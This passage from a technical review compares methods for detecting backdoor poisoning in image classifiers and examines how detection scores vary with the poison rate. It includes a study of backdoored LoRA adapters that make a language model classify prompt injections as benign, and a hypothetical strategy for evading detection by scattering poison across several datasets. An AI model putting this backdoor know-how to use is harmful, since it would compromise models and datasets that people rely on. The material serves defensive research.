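where γ is a small threshold. When a sample's loss falls below γ, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. This keeps the network from simply fitting everything, so that samples it learns quickly remain distinct from the rest. In the version tested by Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, ABL trains this way for 20 passes over the data and isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It then trains on the others and finally makes the model unlearn the isolated ones.

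In ABL, the poison rate affects how often the network trains on poison images and how much of the isolated set can be poison. Over 20 passes through CIFAR-10, the network trains on poison images 1,000 times at a rate of 0.1% and 100,000 times at 10%. If ABL isolates 1% of the dataset, or 500 images, all of them could be poison at a rate of 10%. That may be enough to unlearn the backdoor even though 4,500 poison images remain in the training set. At 0.1%, there are only 50 poison images, so at least 450 of the isolated images must be clean. Qi and colleagues reduced the isolated share to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 because their poison rates were so low.

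The results also depend on γ. If γ is too small, ABL isolates the poison less well, and if γ is too large, the model has more trouble learning the clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values and reported the best result, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose γ this way.

Some attacks are not learned early at any poison rate. *FLARE* tracked the patch and WaNet attacks over the first ten passes. The ASR quickly approached 100% for the all-to-one versions, but for the all-to-all versions it stayed below the accuracy on clean images, presumably because the model has to recognise the object before it can give the next label. *FLARE* also tested untargeted attacks, which give poison images random wrong labels. The ASR for these attacks was close to zero, and the model had no simple rule to learn.

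Another method, DBD, looks for samples that are hard to fit. It first learns features without using the labels, then trains the last layer briefly and treats the half of the dataset with the highest loss as suspicious. This can work for a truck labelled "bird", but clean-label images match their labels. On CIFAR-10, DBD put only 50.5% of the CL poison images in the suspicious half, about as many as a random split would. The fixed split also limits DBD's precision. At a poison rate of 10%, at most one in five suspicious images can be poison.

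### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues' confusion training tries to prevent the model from learning anything except the backdoor. It needs a small set of trusted clean images, by default 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and works as follows:

1. Train a network normally on the suspect dataset. It learns both the birds and the trigger.
2. Continue for 6,000 steps, using two batches at each step. One comes from the suspect dataset, with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the trusted images, with random wrong labels.
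3. Calculate the loss of every image in the original dataset and keep the half with the lowest losses.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with the images kept. Then go back to the full dataset, rank it again and keep a smaller part. The parts are 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100 of the original size.
5. After the sixth round of training, look for classes that seem to contain two groups. In those classes, flag every image whose label the network still predicts.

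In step 2, the loss is

(ℓ(suspect batch) + 19 × ℓ(mislabelled batch)) / 20

The wrong labels therefore have 19 times the weight of the suspect data, and the network soon stops connecting beaks and wings with "bird". But none of the trusted images has a patch, so nothing in the mislabelled batch contradicts the rule that a patch means "bird". The network keeps classifying patched trucks as "bird" while it forgets how to classify clean images.

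The wrong labels change at every step so that the network can't memorise them and go back to fitting everything. They never include the correct label, which pushes accuracy on clean images below random guessing and reduces false alarms. The defender doesn't have to label the trusted images herself, since the network from step 1 can label them well enough.

#### How filtering raises the poison rate

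The filtering in steps 3 and 4 makes the task easier each time. The poison rate in the part kept is

original rate × (share of poison kept ÷ share of all images kept)

A random selection would leave the rate unchanged. If the ranking is good enough to keep all the poison, the rate on CIFAR-10 rises like this:

| Images kept | With 50 poison images | With 150 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (all) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
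| 25,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 500 | 10% | 30% | 100% |

The order of the rounds helps at low poison rates. At first, when the backdoor is weakest, a poison image only has to rank in the top half. By the time it has to rank in the top 1%, the network has trained on data with a far higher proportion of poison. Because each ranking covers the full dataset, an image that drops out in one round can come back in the next.

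The poison's share of its class still matters in step 5. To check a class for two groups, the method reduces its features to two dimensions and separates the images the network fits from those it doesn't. It then compares the fit of two bell-shaped distributions with that of one, and suspects the class if the typical likelihood per image at least doubles. If both groups have the same spread σ, the poison share e and the shift d between the groups must satisfy e(1 − e)d² > 3σ² to pass this test. For a poison share of 1%, d must be at least 17.5σ, but for 9.1% it need only be 6σ. Confusion training can pass the test more easily than ordinary clustering because it makes the network respond very differently to the two groups, which should increase d.

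#### Costs and limits

In Qi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the method took 150 minutes, about twice as long as Spectral Signatures, which took 77. It also needs a network that is easy to train. It gave stable results with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121. With only 250 trusted images, it still found at least 84% of the poison for every attack in the main comparison, but its false positive rate ranged from 2% to 21%.

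Confusion training depends on the network being able to fit the poison without fitting the clean images. An all-to-all attack should make this difficult, since the label it assigns depends on the object in the image. At a poison rate of 1%, confusion training still found 86.6% of the poison, missing about 67 of 500 poisoned images. After retraining on the remaining data, the attack success rate was 5.7%. Qi and colleagues suggest that even this poison is unusual enough for the network to fit separately.

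### The same idea without clean data

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, also trains a network to specialise in the backdoor, but needs no trusted images. It starts with 20 passes of ordinary training over the data, then takes the half with the lowest loss as its initial estimate of the poison.

HARVEY then trains a new network over 20 rounds. In each round, the network makes ten passes learning the suspected poison and one pass unlearning the images that look clean. HARVEY then rechecks the whole dataset and flags every image whose label the network gives a probability above 50%. The half of these with the lowest loss becomes the training set for the next round. Unlike confusion training, HARVEY doesn't fix in advance how many images it will flag.

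The unlearning takes over the role of the mislabelled trusted images. Without this unlearning, HARVEY removed too many clean images, and the final model's accuracy on clean data fell from 93.3% to 86.7% for the patch attack and from 93.6% to 80.9% for WaNet.

By the last round, the network is so biased towards the target class that it also assigns most clean birds to it. HARVEY therefore uses the network from the first round, which retains some information about birds, to remove clean images from the suspected set.

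In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, HARVEY isolated between 98.5% and 100% of the poison. The poison rate was 10% for most attacks and 5% for CL. Between 56% and 75% of the images it isolated were poison. For the patch attack, it removed almost 4,000 clean images along with all 5,000 poison images, but the final model was nearly as accurate as one trained without a defence.

These results are weak evidence about very low poison rates. HARVEY keeps at least 1% of each class's original images in its training set, or 50 per class on CIFAR-10, so that the network doesn't forget whole classes. If the dataset had only 50 poison images, the nine other classes would contribute at least 450 clean images, so repeated filtering could raise the poison rate to about 10% at most. That limit doesn't apply with 5,000 poison images.

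Clean images can also have low loss. Zhao and Wressnegger tested an attack that fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean image, which the network learns as easily as a trigger. HARVEY then isolated more clean images, and in the worst case the final model's accuracy was 88.1%. But HARVEY still removed nearly all the poison, and the attack success rate stayed below 3%.

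## How do measured detection rates change between 0.1% and 10%?

As the poison rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, some detectors improve and several do worse, while confusion training finds nearly all of the poison over most of that range. The direction of the change often depends on the attack, so the same detector can improve against one trigger and get worse against another.

Three studies varied the poison rate while keeping the attack the same, mainly on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues (2022) compared confusion training with SPECTRE and SCAn, which they describe as the strongest of the other detectors. In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared their detector, Cognitive Distillation, with five older ones. Hou and colleagues (2024) tested four methods that check inputs at run time.

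| Study | Task | Poison rates | Detectors | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Find poison in a training set | 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | Confusion training, SPECTRE, SCAn | TPR |
| Huang and colleagues | Find poison in a training set | 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5%, 10% | Cognitive Distillation, ABL, activation clustering, Spectral Signatures, STRIP, a frequency detector | AUROC |
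| Hou and colleagues | Flag triggered inputs at run time | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% (IBD-PSC also at 0.5% and 1%) | IBD-PSC, STRIP, TeCo, SCALE-UP | AUROC and F1 |

The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random poison sample a more suspicious score than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Unlike the TPR, it doesn't depend on where the defender sets the cutoff.

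In training-set detection, the poison rate changes both the model and the samples the detector has to search. In run-time detection, testers can use the same clean and triggered inputs at every poison rate, so only the model changes.

### Below 1%

Confusion training detected close to 100% of poison images at most poison rates and against most attacks. At a rate of 0.1% (50 poison images), it detected a smaller share of the poison from SIG, Dynamic, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. Qi and colleagues describe the drop as slight and report that confusion training still performed about as well as SPECTRE and SCAn, or better.

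Their main experiments, which used the same setup, give exact values at 0.3%:

| Attack at a 0.3% poison rate | Confusion training, TPR | SPECTRE, TPR | SCAn, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, Trojan and CL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Dynamic | 99.8% | 100% | 96.0% |
| TaCT | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 90.2% | 0% |

The type of attack can affect detection more than the poison rate does. With the same number of poison images, SCAn found all the poison from three attacks and none from three others. Confusion training found only 83.6% of the poison from an attack that rotates images, even though that attack's poison rate was 1%, more than three times the rate of the attacks in the table.

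TPRs at 0.1% are also noisy because each of the 50 poison images accounts for two percentage points. If a detector had a 90% chance of finding each image independently, its TPR would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about four points. A small drop at this rate could be partly due to chance, especially in a single run.

For SIG, the problem may be that the attack itself is weak. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, SIG with 250 randomly chosen images had an ASR of only about 50%. With 50 images, the network may hardly learn the trigger, so there would be little for confusion training to detect.

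But detection can also get harder at low poison rates while the attack still works. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the corner patch had an ASR of 100% at every poison rate, yet the AUROC of their run-time detector, IBD-PSC, was 0.955 at a rate of 0.5% and 0.999 at 2%. The difference was larger for BATT, an attack that uses a spatial transformation as its trigger. Its ASR was already 96.1% at a rate of 0.5%, but the AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.999 at 2%. Evidently, a trigger can control the model's answer at poison rates too low to reliably produce the very stable predictions that IBD-PSC detects.

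The other measure in these tests is F1, the harmonic mean of the TPR and precision, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that carry the trigger. For the patch, F1 fell from 0.950 at a poison rate of 0.5% to 0.928 at 2%. The detector ranked the inputs better at the higher rate, but its fixed cutoff separated them slightly less well.

### Scores that barely change

Cognitive Distillation looks for predictions that depend on very few pixels. For each image x, it learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It uses the mask to make a second image,

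x′ = m × x + (1 − m) × random colour

and then adjusts the mask to minimise

|f(x) − f(x′)| + α × (sum of the mask values) + β × (roughness of the mask)

Here f is the model's output, and α and β are weights. The first term keeps the output the same, the second removes as many pixels as possible, and the third keeps the mask smooth. The mask for a clean picture of a truck usually has to keep a good part of the truck, but if the picture contains the attacker's patch, the mask may only have to keep the patch. The detector treats the images with the smallest masks as suspicious.

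This can also work for triggers that cover the whole image, because the model seems to use only part of them. Huang and colleagues reduced eight such triggers to the pixels the masks had kept, about 40% of the image, and trained new models with them. The attacks were nearly as successful as before.

Cognitive Distillation was tested against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 with several networks. At a 5% poison rate, it had an average AUROC of at least 0.88 for every attack when it compared the model's final outputs. Its performance was fairly stable from 1% to 5%, which makes sense because the size of one image's mask doesn't depend directly on how many other images carry the trigger.

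ABL, activation clustering and Spectral Signatures were much more sensitive to the poison rate than STRIP, which depends less directly on the amount of poison.

The frequency detector was more stable too, but a detector can be stable because it works at every rate or because it fails at every rate. It uses a classifier that the researchers had trained beforehand on GTSRB images with many artificial triggers. It looks for unusual frequencies in each image and never uses the model trained on the poison, so the score it gives an image cannot depend on the poison rate. Its AUROC at 5% was 0.989 for CL but only 0.513 for Smooth, an attack that hides its frequency traces.

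### Is less poison always harder to find?

At least between 2% and 10%, where all three attacks worked on CIFAR-10, the run-time tests allow a simple check of Qi and colleagues' view that attacks with low poison rates are harder to defend against. The tests included IBD-PSC, STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo, the last of which corrupts an image in various ways and checks how consistent the prediction remains.

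| Detector and attack | AUROC at 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, patch | 0.881 | 0.895 | 0.868 | 0.769 | 0.931 |
| STRIP, WaNet | 0.493 | 0.485 | 0.479 | 0.466 | 0.469 |
| STRIP, BATT | 0.779 | 0.650 | 0.656 | 0.808 | 0.449 |
| TeCo, patch | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| TeCo, WaNet | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.906 | 0.923 |
| TeCo, BATT | 0.803 | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.871 | 0.914 |
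| SCALE-UP, patch | 0.959 | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| SCALE-UP, WaNet | 0.746 | 0.766 | 0.730 | 0.689 | 0.672 |
| SCALE-UP, BATT | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| IBD-PSC, patch | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IBD-PSC, WaNet | 0.966 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| IBD-PSC, BATT | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

Small differences mean little here, because the standard deviation of IBD-PSC's scores was mostly below 0.02 when Hou and colleagues repeated three attacks with each of the ten classes as the target. With 0.02 as a rough threshold, the AUROC was higher at 10% than at 2% in two of the nine combinations that involve the three older detectors, lower in four, and about the same in three. IBD-PSC's scores hardly changed for any of the attacks.

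These results don't support a general rule that less poison is harder to find, and some of the changes are too erratic to support the opposite rule. For example, STRIP's AUROC for BATT fell, rose and then fell below 0.5, which looks more like variation between individual models than an effect of the poison rate.

Detection declined most clearly for WaNet. All three older detectors scored lower on it at 10% than at 2%, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell at each step after 4%. Meanwhile, WaNet's ASR rose from 96.8% to 99.7%, so a more successful attack was harder to detect. Perhaps the network learns the warp more precisely from more examples, so the changes these detectors make to an image destroy the trigger more easily.

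That explanation wouldn't apply to IBD-PSC, which changes the model, not the image. On a subset of ImageNet, its AUROC for WaNet fell from 1.000 at a poison rate of 6% to 0.967 at 10%, while the ASR rose from 78.6% to 96.7%. Its AUROC for the patch and BATT stayed above 0.99 at every rate from 2% to 10%.

Cognitive Distillation also did slightly worse at high rates. Its AUROC dropped above 5% for Blend, WaNet and two attacks that change an image's style, DFST and Smooth. The network might learn to use more of a trigger when it sees more poisoned examples, which would make the masks larger. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues made patches bigger and blended pictures more visible, both of which could make the poison harder to detect. They did not test whether a higher poison rate has the same effect on the masks.

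A higher AUROC doesn't always help the person using the detector. TeCo's AUROC for BATT rose from 0.803 to 0.914 as the poison rate increased from 2% to 10%, but its F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. If half of the inputs carry a trigger, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. TeCo's default cutoff may therefore have flagged almost every input at every poison rate, even though its ranking of the inputs improved.

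### When the amount of poison changes the detector's settings

For SPECTRE, Qi and colleagues used the same removal rule as for Spectral Signatures, but only in the five CIFAR-10 classes that looked most suspicious. The rule removed 1.5 times the number of poison images, up to half of the class, so a higher poison rate made SPECTRE remove more images whether or not the poison was easier to recognise.

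The next table shows the consequences for a dirty-label attack that draws its images evenly from the other classes, assuming that the target class is one of the five. The last column shows how much poison SPECTRE would catch if it picked images from the target class at random.

| Poison rate | Images removed | Lowest possible FPR | TPR with random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 375 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
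| 0.3% | 1,125 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 1,875 | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 3,750 | 6.6% | 13.6% |
| 5% | about 13,200 | 22.5% | 50% |
| 10% | about 13,900 | 19.8% | 50% |

SPECTRE's measured FPR agrees with this, at 2.0% for all eight attacks with a poison rate of 0.3% and 22.7% for WaNet at 5%. Under these rules, TPR would rise from 1.5% to 50% even for a detector that cannot recognise poison within a class. SPECTRE's curve is therefore useful only alongside its FPR.

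In the 10% row, half of the target class is 5,000 images, exactly the number of poison images. SPECTRE can therefore reach a TPR of 100% only if it ranks every poison image above every clean one. At lower rates, it can reach 100% even if it ranks some clean images above poison ones.

#### False alarms in confusion training

Confusion training doesn't use the true poison rate, and its last round always trains on 500 CIFAR-10 images. At a poison rate of 0.3%, most of these images must be clean, so the network may continue to fit other clean images like them.

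This might lead to fewer false alarms at higher poison rates. For the eight attacks at a 0.3% poison rate, the FPR was 0.7% to 3.5%. It was 0.3% for SIG and 0.7% for ISSBA, both at 2%, and 0.3% for WaNet at 5%. The same three attacks had the lowest FPRs with a trusted set of 250 images instead of 2,000: 2.0% for SIG, 5.4% for ISSBA and 10.8% for WaNet, compared with 11.0% to 21.4% for the rest. The triggers also differ, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason to plot the FPR as well as the TPR, since the number of clean images lost could change a lot while the TPR stays at 100%.

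The fixed size of the last round may also hurt detection at high rates. Confusion training found less of the Adap-Patch poison at these rates, although it still did better than SPECTRE and SCAn. At a 10% rate, the dataset has 5,000 poison images, and the last round trains on at most 500 of them. If these are the easiest ones, the network might no longer fit some of the others. Detection of an ordinary patch attack should suffer less, because any 500 of its poison images show the same trigger.

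#### A nearly perfect score on ImageNet

Confusion training had a TPR of 99.5% for BadNet and 100% for Trojan and Blend, with an FPR of 0.1%, at a 1% poison rate on the full ImageNet dataset.

However, these scores don't measure how well the method separated the poison from the clean images of the target class. One class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so a detector that discarded every image with the target label would have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of about 0.1%. It would lower the final model's overall accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Confusion training did not do exactly this for BadNet, since it missed 0.5% of the poison. Still, the FPR within the target class would be more informative than the overall FPR.

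In run-time tests on CIFAR-10 at the default poison rate of 10%, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.984 against the WaNet attack. It still wrongly flagged 69.2% of clean images from the target class, compared with 8.2% of clean images from other classes.

### The same detector, different results

All three studies tested STRIP, and their results agree only for the patch. The table shows TPRs for Qi and colleagues, where guessing would give about 10%, and AUROCs for the other two studies.

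| Attack | Qi and colleagues, training set | Huang and colleagues, training set | Hou and colleagues, run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | TPR 100% at a 0.3% rate | AUROC 0.979 at 5% | AUROC 0.931 at 10% |
| Blend | TPR 14.0% at a 0.3% rate | AUROC 0.846 at 5% | AUROC 0.453 at 10% |
| WaNet | TPR 4.3% at a 5% rate | AUROC 0.850 at 5% | AUROC 0.469 at 10% |

The poison rate cannot explain the disagreement about WaNet, because the first two studies both used 5%. STRIP did worse than guessing in one and quite well in the other. The frequency detector's results differed even more, with a TPR of 6.1% and an FPR of 10.8% in the first study but an AUROC of 0.963 in the second.

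Huang and colleagues found that WaNet's original settings were too weak when the attacker doesn't control the training, so they enlarged the grid of random shifts to 32 by 32, or one shift for every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. Neighbouring pixels can then move in unrelated directions, so the result should look more like noise than like the smooth warp of the original attack. Such noise would be much easier to catch with a frequency detector.

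Cover samples probably matter too. Hou and colleagues included them in WaNet, as in the original recipe. They also tried Cognitive Distillation on training sets, where its AUROC for WaNet was 0.710, compared with the 0.957 its developers reported. It found 30.3% of the poison with an FPR of 12.1%. For the patch, which has no cover samples, the AUROC was 0.980, slightly better than the developers' 0.940.

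The poison rate may account for part of that gap. The number of images that IBD-PSC removed in the same experiment suggests that about 5,000 were poisoned, a rate of 10%, whereas the developers' figure is for 5%. Cognitive Distillation performed worse on WaNet above 5%, but its developers call that drop slight, so a fall of almost 0.25 probably has more to do with the attack's settings.

Another detector, MSPC, changes pixel values as SCALE-UP does, but only in selected parts of the image. Its AUROC for WaNet in this experiment was 0.747, lower than in the paper that introduced it. Hou and colleagues suspect that the cover samples caused the difference, since the original tests of MSPC used WaNet without them.

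Results for Spectral Signatures from different studies could suggest that more poison makes even a simple patch harder to find. At a poison rate of 0.3%, the detector found all of the patch poison in the 2022 experiments, with a false positive rate of 4.2%. At 5%, its average AUROC in the 2023 experiments was only 0.629. Some decline is expected from the method itself, because at 5% the poison makes up a third of the target class.

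But the studies also differ in ways unrelated to the poison rate. Qi and colleagues used the true number of poison images to set the detector. Huang and colleagues did not give the detector the target class, which they say explains its poor results. They also averaged the results over six networks, and the performance of both Spectral Signatures and activation clustering varied between them.

Another difference is data augmentation, which means training on slightly altered copies of the images. Huang and colleagues left it out because it can weaken attacks. Qi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it makes the features of poison and clean images easier to separate. They also found that, at a poison rate of 0.3%, the Adap-Blend poison stood out much more clearly in a standard ResNet18 (11.2 million parameters) than in a small ResNet20 (270,000 parameters).

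## What does a detection score mean when the attack has failed?

If an attack leaves no backdoor, a low detection score may only mean that the model contains nothing for the detector to find. A high score can also mislead, because it may be calculated only on the few triggered inputs that still fool the model. There is no need to detect a failed attack on a finished model, but poison in a dataset is still worth finding because the same samples can work on another model.

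### Dashes and missing rates

Researchers leave out the poison rates at which an attack fails, print a dash instead of a score, or score only the triggered inputs on which the attack still works. Hou and colleagues do all three in their tests of IBD-PSC, the run-time detector that enlarges some of a model's parameters. Their main sweep covers only rates at which the ASR is above 80%. In a further test on the ImageNet subset, WaNet has an ASR of 0.4% at a poison rate of 2%, and they print dashes for the detector's scores. At 4%, where the ASR is 18.2%, they report an AUROC of 0.944 but no F1.

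Leaving out a rate keeps failed attacks from distorting the results, but readers may not know whether the attack failed there or nobody tried it. A dash next to the ASR makes this clear. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* uses dashes in this way for its run-time defence, CleanSight, which checks whether an image draws an unusual amount of the model's attention away from the text. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on 3,000 examples with varying amounts of poison:

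| Poison rate | Poison samples | ASR, patch | ASR, blended picture | ASR, ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 300 | 98.8% | 92.6% | 37.1% |
| 1% | 30 | 100% | 87.5% | 57.0% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row of the table has a dash for both TPR and FPR, with a remark that a defence is unnecessary. The dash is reasonable for the TPR. But the row covers only three poison samples, and the table has nothing between three and 30, so it does not show how CleanSight performs when an attack only just works.

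The FPR would be useful even where a dash replaces it. Measuring false alarms takes only clean inputs, and a model's owner has to put up with false alarms whether or not the model has a backdoor. CleanSight's FPR was between 1% and 7% at the other three poison rates. Hou and colleagues did measure false alarms on models trained without poison, where IBD-PSC flagged 2% to 3% of clean inputs on CIFAR-10, 6% to 7% on GTSRB and less than 0.4% on the ImageNet subset.

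### Scoring only the triggers that work

On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues also tested WaNet at poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, where its ASR was 3.9% and 28.6%. Before scoring the detectors, they removed all triggered images that the model did not assign to the target class. They took this step from Backdoor-Toolbox, a public collection of code for attacks and defences.

| Detector | AUROC at 0.5% | TPR at 0.5% | FPR at 0.5% | AUROC at 1% | TPR at 1% | FPR at 1% |
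|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.403 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 0.421 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| TeCo | 1.000 | 100% | 15.6% | 1.000 | 100% | 6.8% |
| SCALE-UP | 0.461 | 44.0% | 38.9% | 0.467 | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| IBD-PSC | 0.936 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 0.953 | 100% | 12.9% |

This makes sense for a run-time detector. If the model still recognises a warped truck as a truck, the attacker has gained nothing, and the detector can let the image through. But the TPR then measures only the share of successful attacks that the detector flags. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, and an ASR of 3.9% means that about 351 of them fooled the model. IBD-PSC flagged 79.1% of those, or about 278. The scores exclude the other 8,649 warped images.

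Some of the 351 may be ordinary mistakes. Hou and colleagues' clean model was 94.4% accurate. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 0.6% of images from other classes to the target class, or 56 of the 9,000. Warping an image probably causes a few more errors, even in a model with no backdoor. The detector's score could therefore depend partly on how it treats ordinary mistakes.

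The set of images also changes with the poison rate. About 351 images count at a rate of 0.5%, 2,574 at 1% and, if the same rule applied, 8,712 at 2%. The images that count at the lowest rate may be the ones on which the warp works best. Plotting the detector's score against the poison rate would therefore compare different groups of images, and a change in the score could come from how the images were selected.

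But filtering doesn't guarantee a high score. On the same data, STRIP and SCALE-UP ranked the successful triggers worse than chance, while TeCo ranked them perfectly.

#### Scores that don't fit together

At 0.5%, IBD-PSC also had an FPR of 86.4%, so it blocked most of the clean images, and it flagged a smaller share of the successful triggers than of the clean images. A poor cutoff can produce this result even when the ranking is good, but the result limits how good the ranking can be.

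The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the TPR against the FPR as the cutoff changes, and the curve never falls. If it passes through an FPR of 0.864 and a TPR of 0.791, the TPR is at most 0.791 to the left of that point and at most 1 to the right. The area is therefore at most

0.864 × 0.791 + 0.136 × 1 = 0.82

The reported AUROC is 0.936. The reported F1 of 0.927 has the same problem, because with a TPR of 0.791 it could not exceed 0.88 even if the detector raised no false alarms. These figures can't all come from the same set of scores. There may be a misprint, or the researchers may have used different runs or images. The result at 0.5% is therefore not good evidence that IBD-PSC works at such a low rate, although Hou and colleagues call it highly effective there. The figures for 1% don't have this contradiction.

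#### Why this doesn't work for training sets

The same filter would be much less useful for finding poison in a training set. Mislabelled truck images that the network had only memorised would all pass, even if the trigger had no effect on new images. To find out whether the attack worked, researchers have to put the trigger on images the model has not seen.

### Does a failed attack need detecting?

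One argument is that a detection score means nothing when the attack has failed. Detection is meant to stop the attacker from controlling the model, and a failed attack gives her no control. A detector therefore does no harm by missing the poison, but it may do some if it removes a lot of clean data to find it.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) adds the theoretical claim that an attack must be detectable if it works. The paper considers whether someone has poisoned a data source that was once clean. It assumes that the clean data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the samples does not change their probability, and it puts no limit on the attacker's computing power.

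They argue that poison can work only if the poisoned data depend statistically on the clean data, and that a test can detect this dependence. Their Conformal Separability Test runs in polynomial time, whereas an earlier method with a guarantee could take exponential time. In their experiments, its false negative rate (the share of poison missed) was 1.2% higher than a leading detector's on GTSRB but 0.5% lower on CIFAR. Its false positive rate was slightly lower on both.

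If the claim is right, poison that no test can detect also fails as an attack. This would reassure anyone worried about very low poison rates, but the guarantee is limited. The test only has to do better than guessing, so being right 51% of the time would be enough. The guarantee also requires a source that was once clean, and a dataset collected from the internet may never have been clean. It doesn't cover whether failed poison is harmless or how easy it is to detect.

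#### Five poison samples in a language model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives an example of a failed attack that a detector correctly ignored. A LoRA adapter is a small file of changes to a language model's weights. People share these files online so that others can adapt the model to a task. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples. To make the poisoned examples, Lelle put a reference to a technical standard in front of some injections and labelled them benign.

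The trigger worked on all 60 injections in the test set with 25 poison examples, but on none with five, or about 0.9% of the training data. The clean adapter let one of the 60 through.

Lelle's detector checks an adapter for a backdoor by putting a series of phrases in front of the test injections, measuring how often each phrase makes the model answer "benign", and subtracting the average rate from the highest. A large gap means that one phrase has an unusual effect. The gap was 0.015 for the clean adapter and 0.016 for the adapter with five poison examples, both below the cutoff of 0.025. It was about 0.7 for an adapter with 25 poison examples. Lelle considers the low score for the five-example adapter correct because the attack failed and the adapter contains no working backdoor.

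The failed attack may still have left a trace in the weights. Lelle also measured how much the size of the weight changes varied between parts of the model. The variation was between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) for four clean adapters and 1.101 for the adapter with five poison examples. But the last figure comes from only one adapter, and the average was lower with 15 or 20 poison examples, so the measure does not simply rise with the amount of poison. Even if the difference is real, a detector based on weights could flag an adapter that behaves normally. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on whether the user is looking for a backdoor or for signs of tampering.

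### When a failed attack can still do harm

#### Another model

Someone may later train a different model on the same dataset. Lelle repeated the attack with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, again using five poison examples. In three runs, each with a different random choice of examples, the ASR was 3.3%, 15.0% and 58.3%. The detector's result was also very different, with a gap of 0.382 for the one 7B adapter tested. The smaller model's low score was therefore accurate for that adapter but would have been a poor guide to whether the data was safe.

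Adapter settings can also matter. With 25 poison examples in the 1.5B model, the average ASR was 52.8% for rank-8 adapters and 100% for rank-16 adapters, which have twice as many parameters. The random choice of examples also made a large difference in this model when the number of poison examples was close to the minimum the attack needs. With 22 poison examples, the standard deviation of the ASR over three runs was 22 percentage points. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe, even for the same model.

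#### More training

Longer training repeats each poison example more often. Lelle trained for 200 steps with 16 examples per step, or 3,200 examples in total. That is just under six passes over the data, so the five poison examples were used about 29 times between them. Ten times as many steps would raise this to about 290. The image experiments with WaNet suggest that the length of training could matter, although the studies with longer and shorter training also differed in other ways.

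Repeating samples could have a similar effect. Owners of unbalanced datasets often repeat examples from small classes, which would also repeat any poison in those classes. But five copies each of five poison images would probably be less useful to an attacker than 25 different ones, because the copies don't show the model what the trigger looks like on other images. The model might only memorise the five images more firmly.

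#### Several small poisonings

An attacker could also put a little poison in several datasets and wait for someone to combine them. Suppose five datasets each have 546 clean and five poison examples, all with the same trigger and target. The combined dataset has 25 poison examples among 2,755. The poison rate is still 0.9%, but the number of poison examples is now the same as in Lelle's successful attack.

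Whether the combined attack works depends on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. Souly and colleagues' experiments with language models suggest that the number does. If so, datasets that are harmless individually could together plant a backdoor. A defender who trained a 1.5B adapter on each dataset and tested it would find nothing wrong with any of them.

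Some related evidence comes from federated training, in which many participants train a model together without sharing their data. Lelle cites 2026 experiments by Zhao et al. in which the poison made up less than 10% of the data and was spread across participants who were not attackers. The ASR was still above 85%, and defences designed to find malicious participants did not catch the attack. This shows that scattered poison can add up, but not that as few as five examples per source would be enough.

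These objections apply mainly to training data. The owner of a model that will not be trained further can ignore an attack that failed on it. A dataset's publisher does not know which models others will train on it, so even poison that failed in tests is worth removing. The poison also shows that someone has tampered with the source, which is a reason to check other data from it.

### What happens to the poison that remains?

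A detector can be useful even if it misses some poison samples. Esfandiari and colleagues describe the aim as keeping out enough poison that the attack can't succeed. The natural test is to remove what the detector flags, train a new model on the rest and measure that model's ASR.

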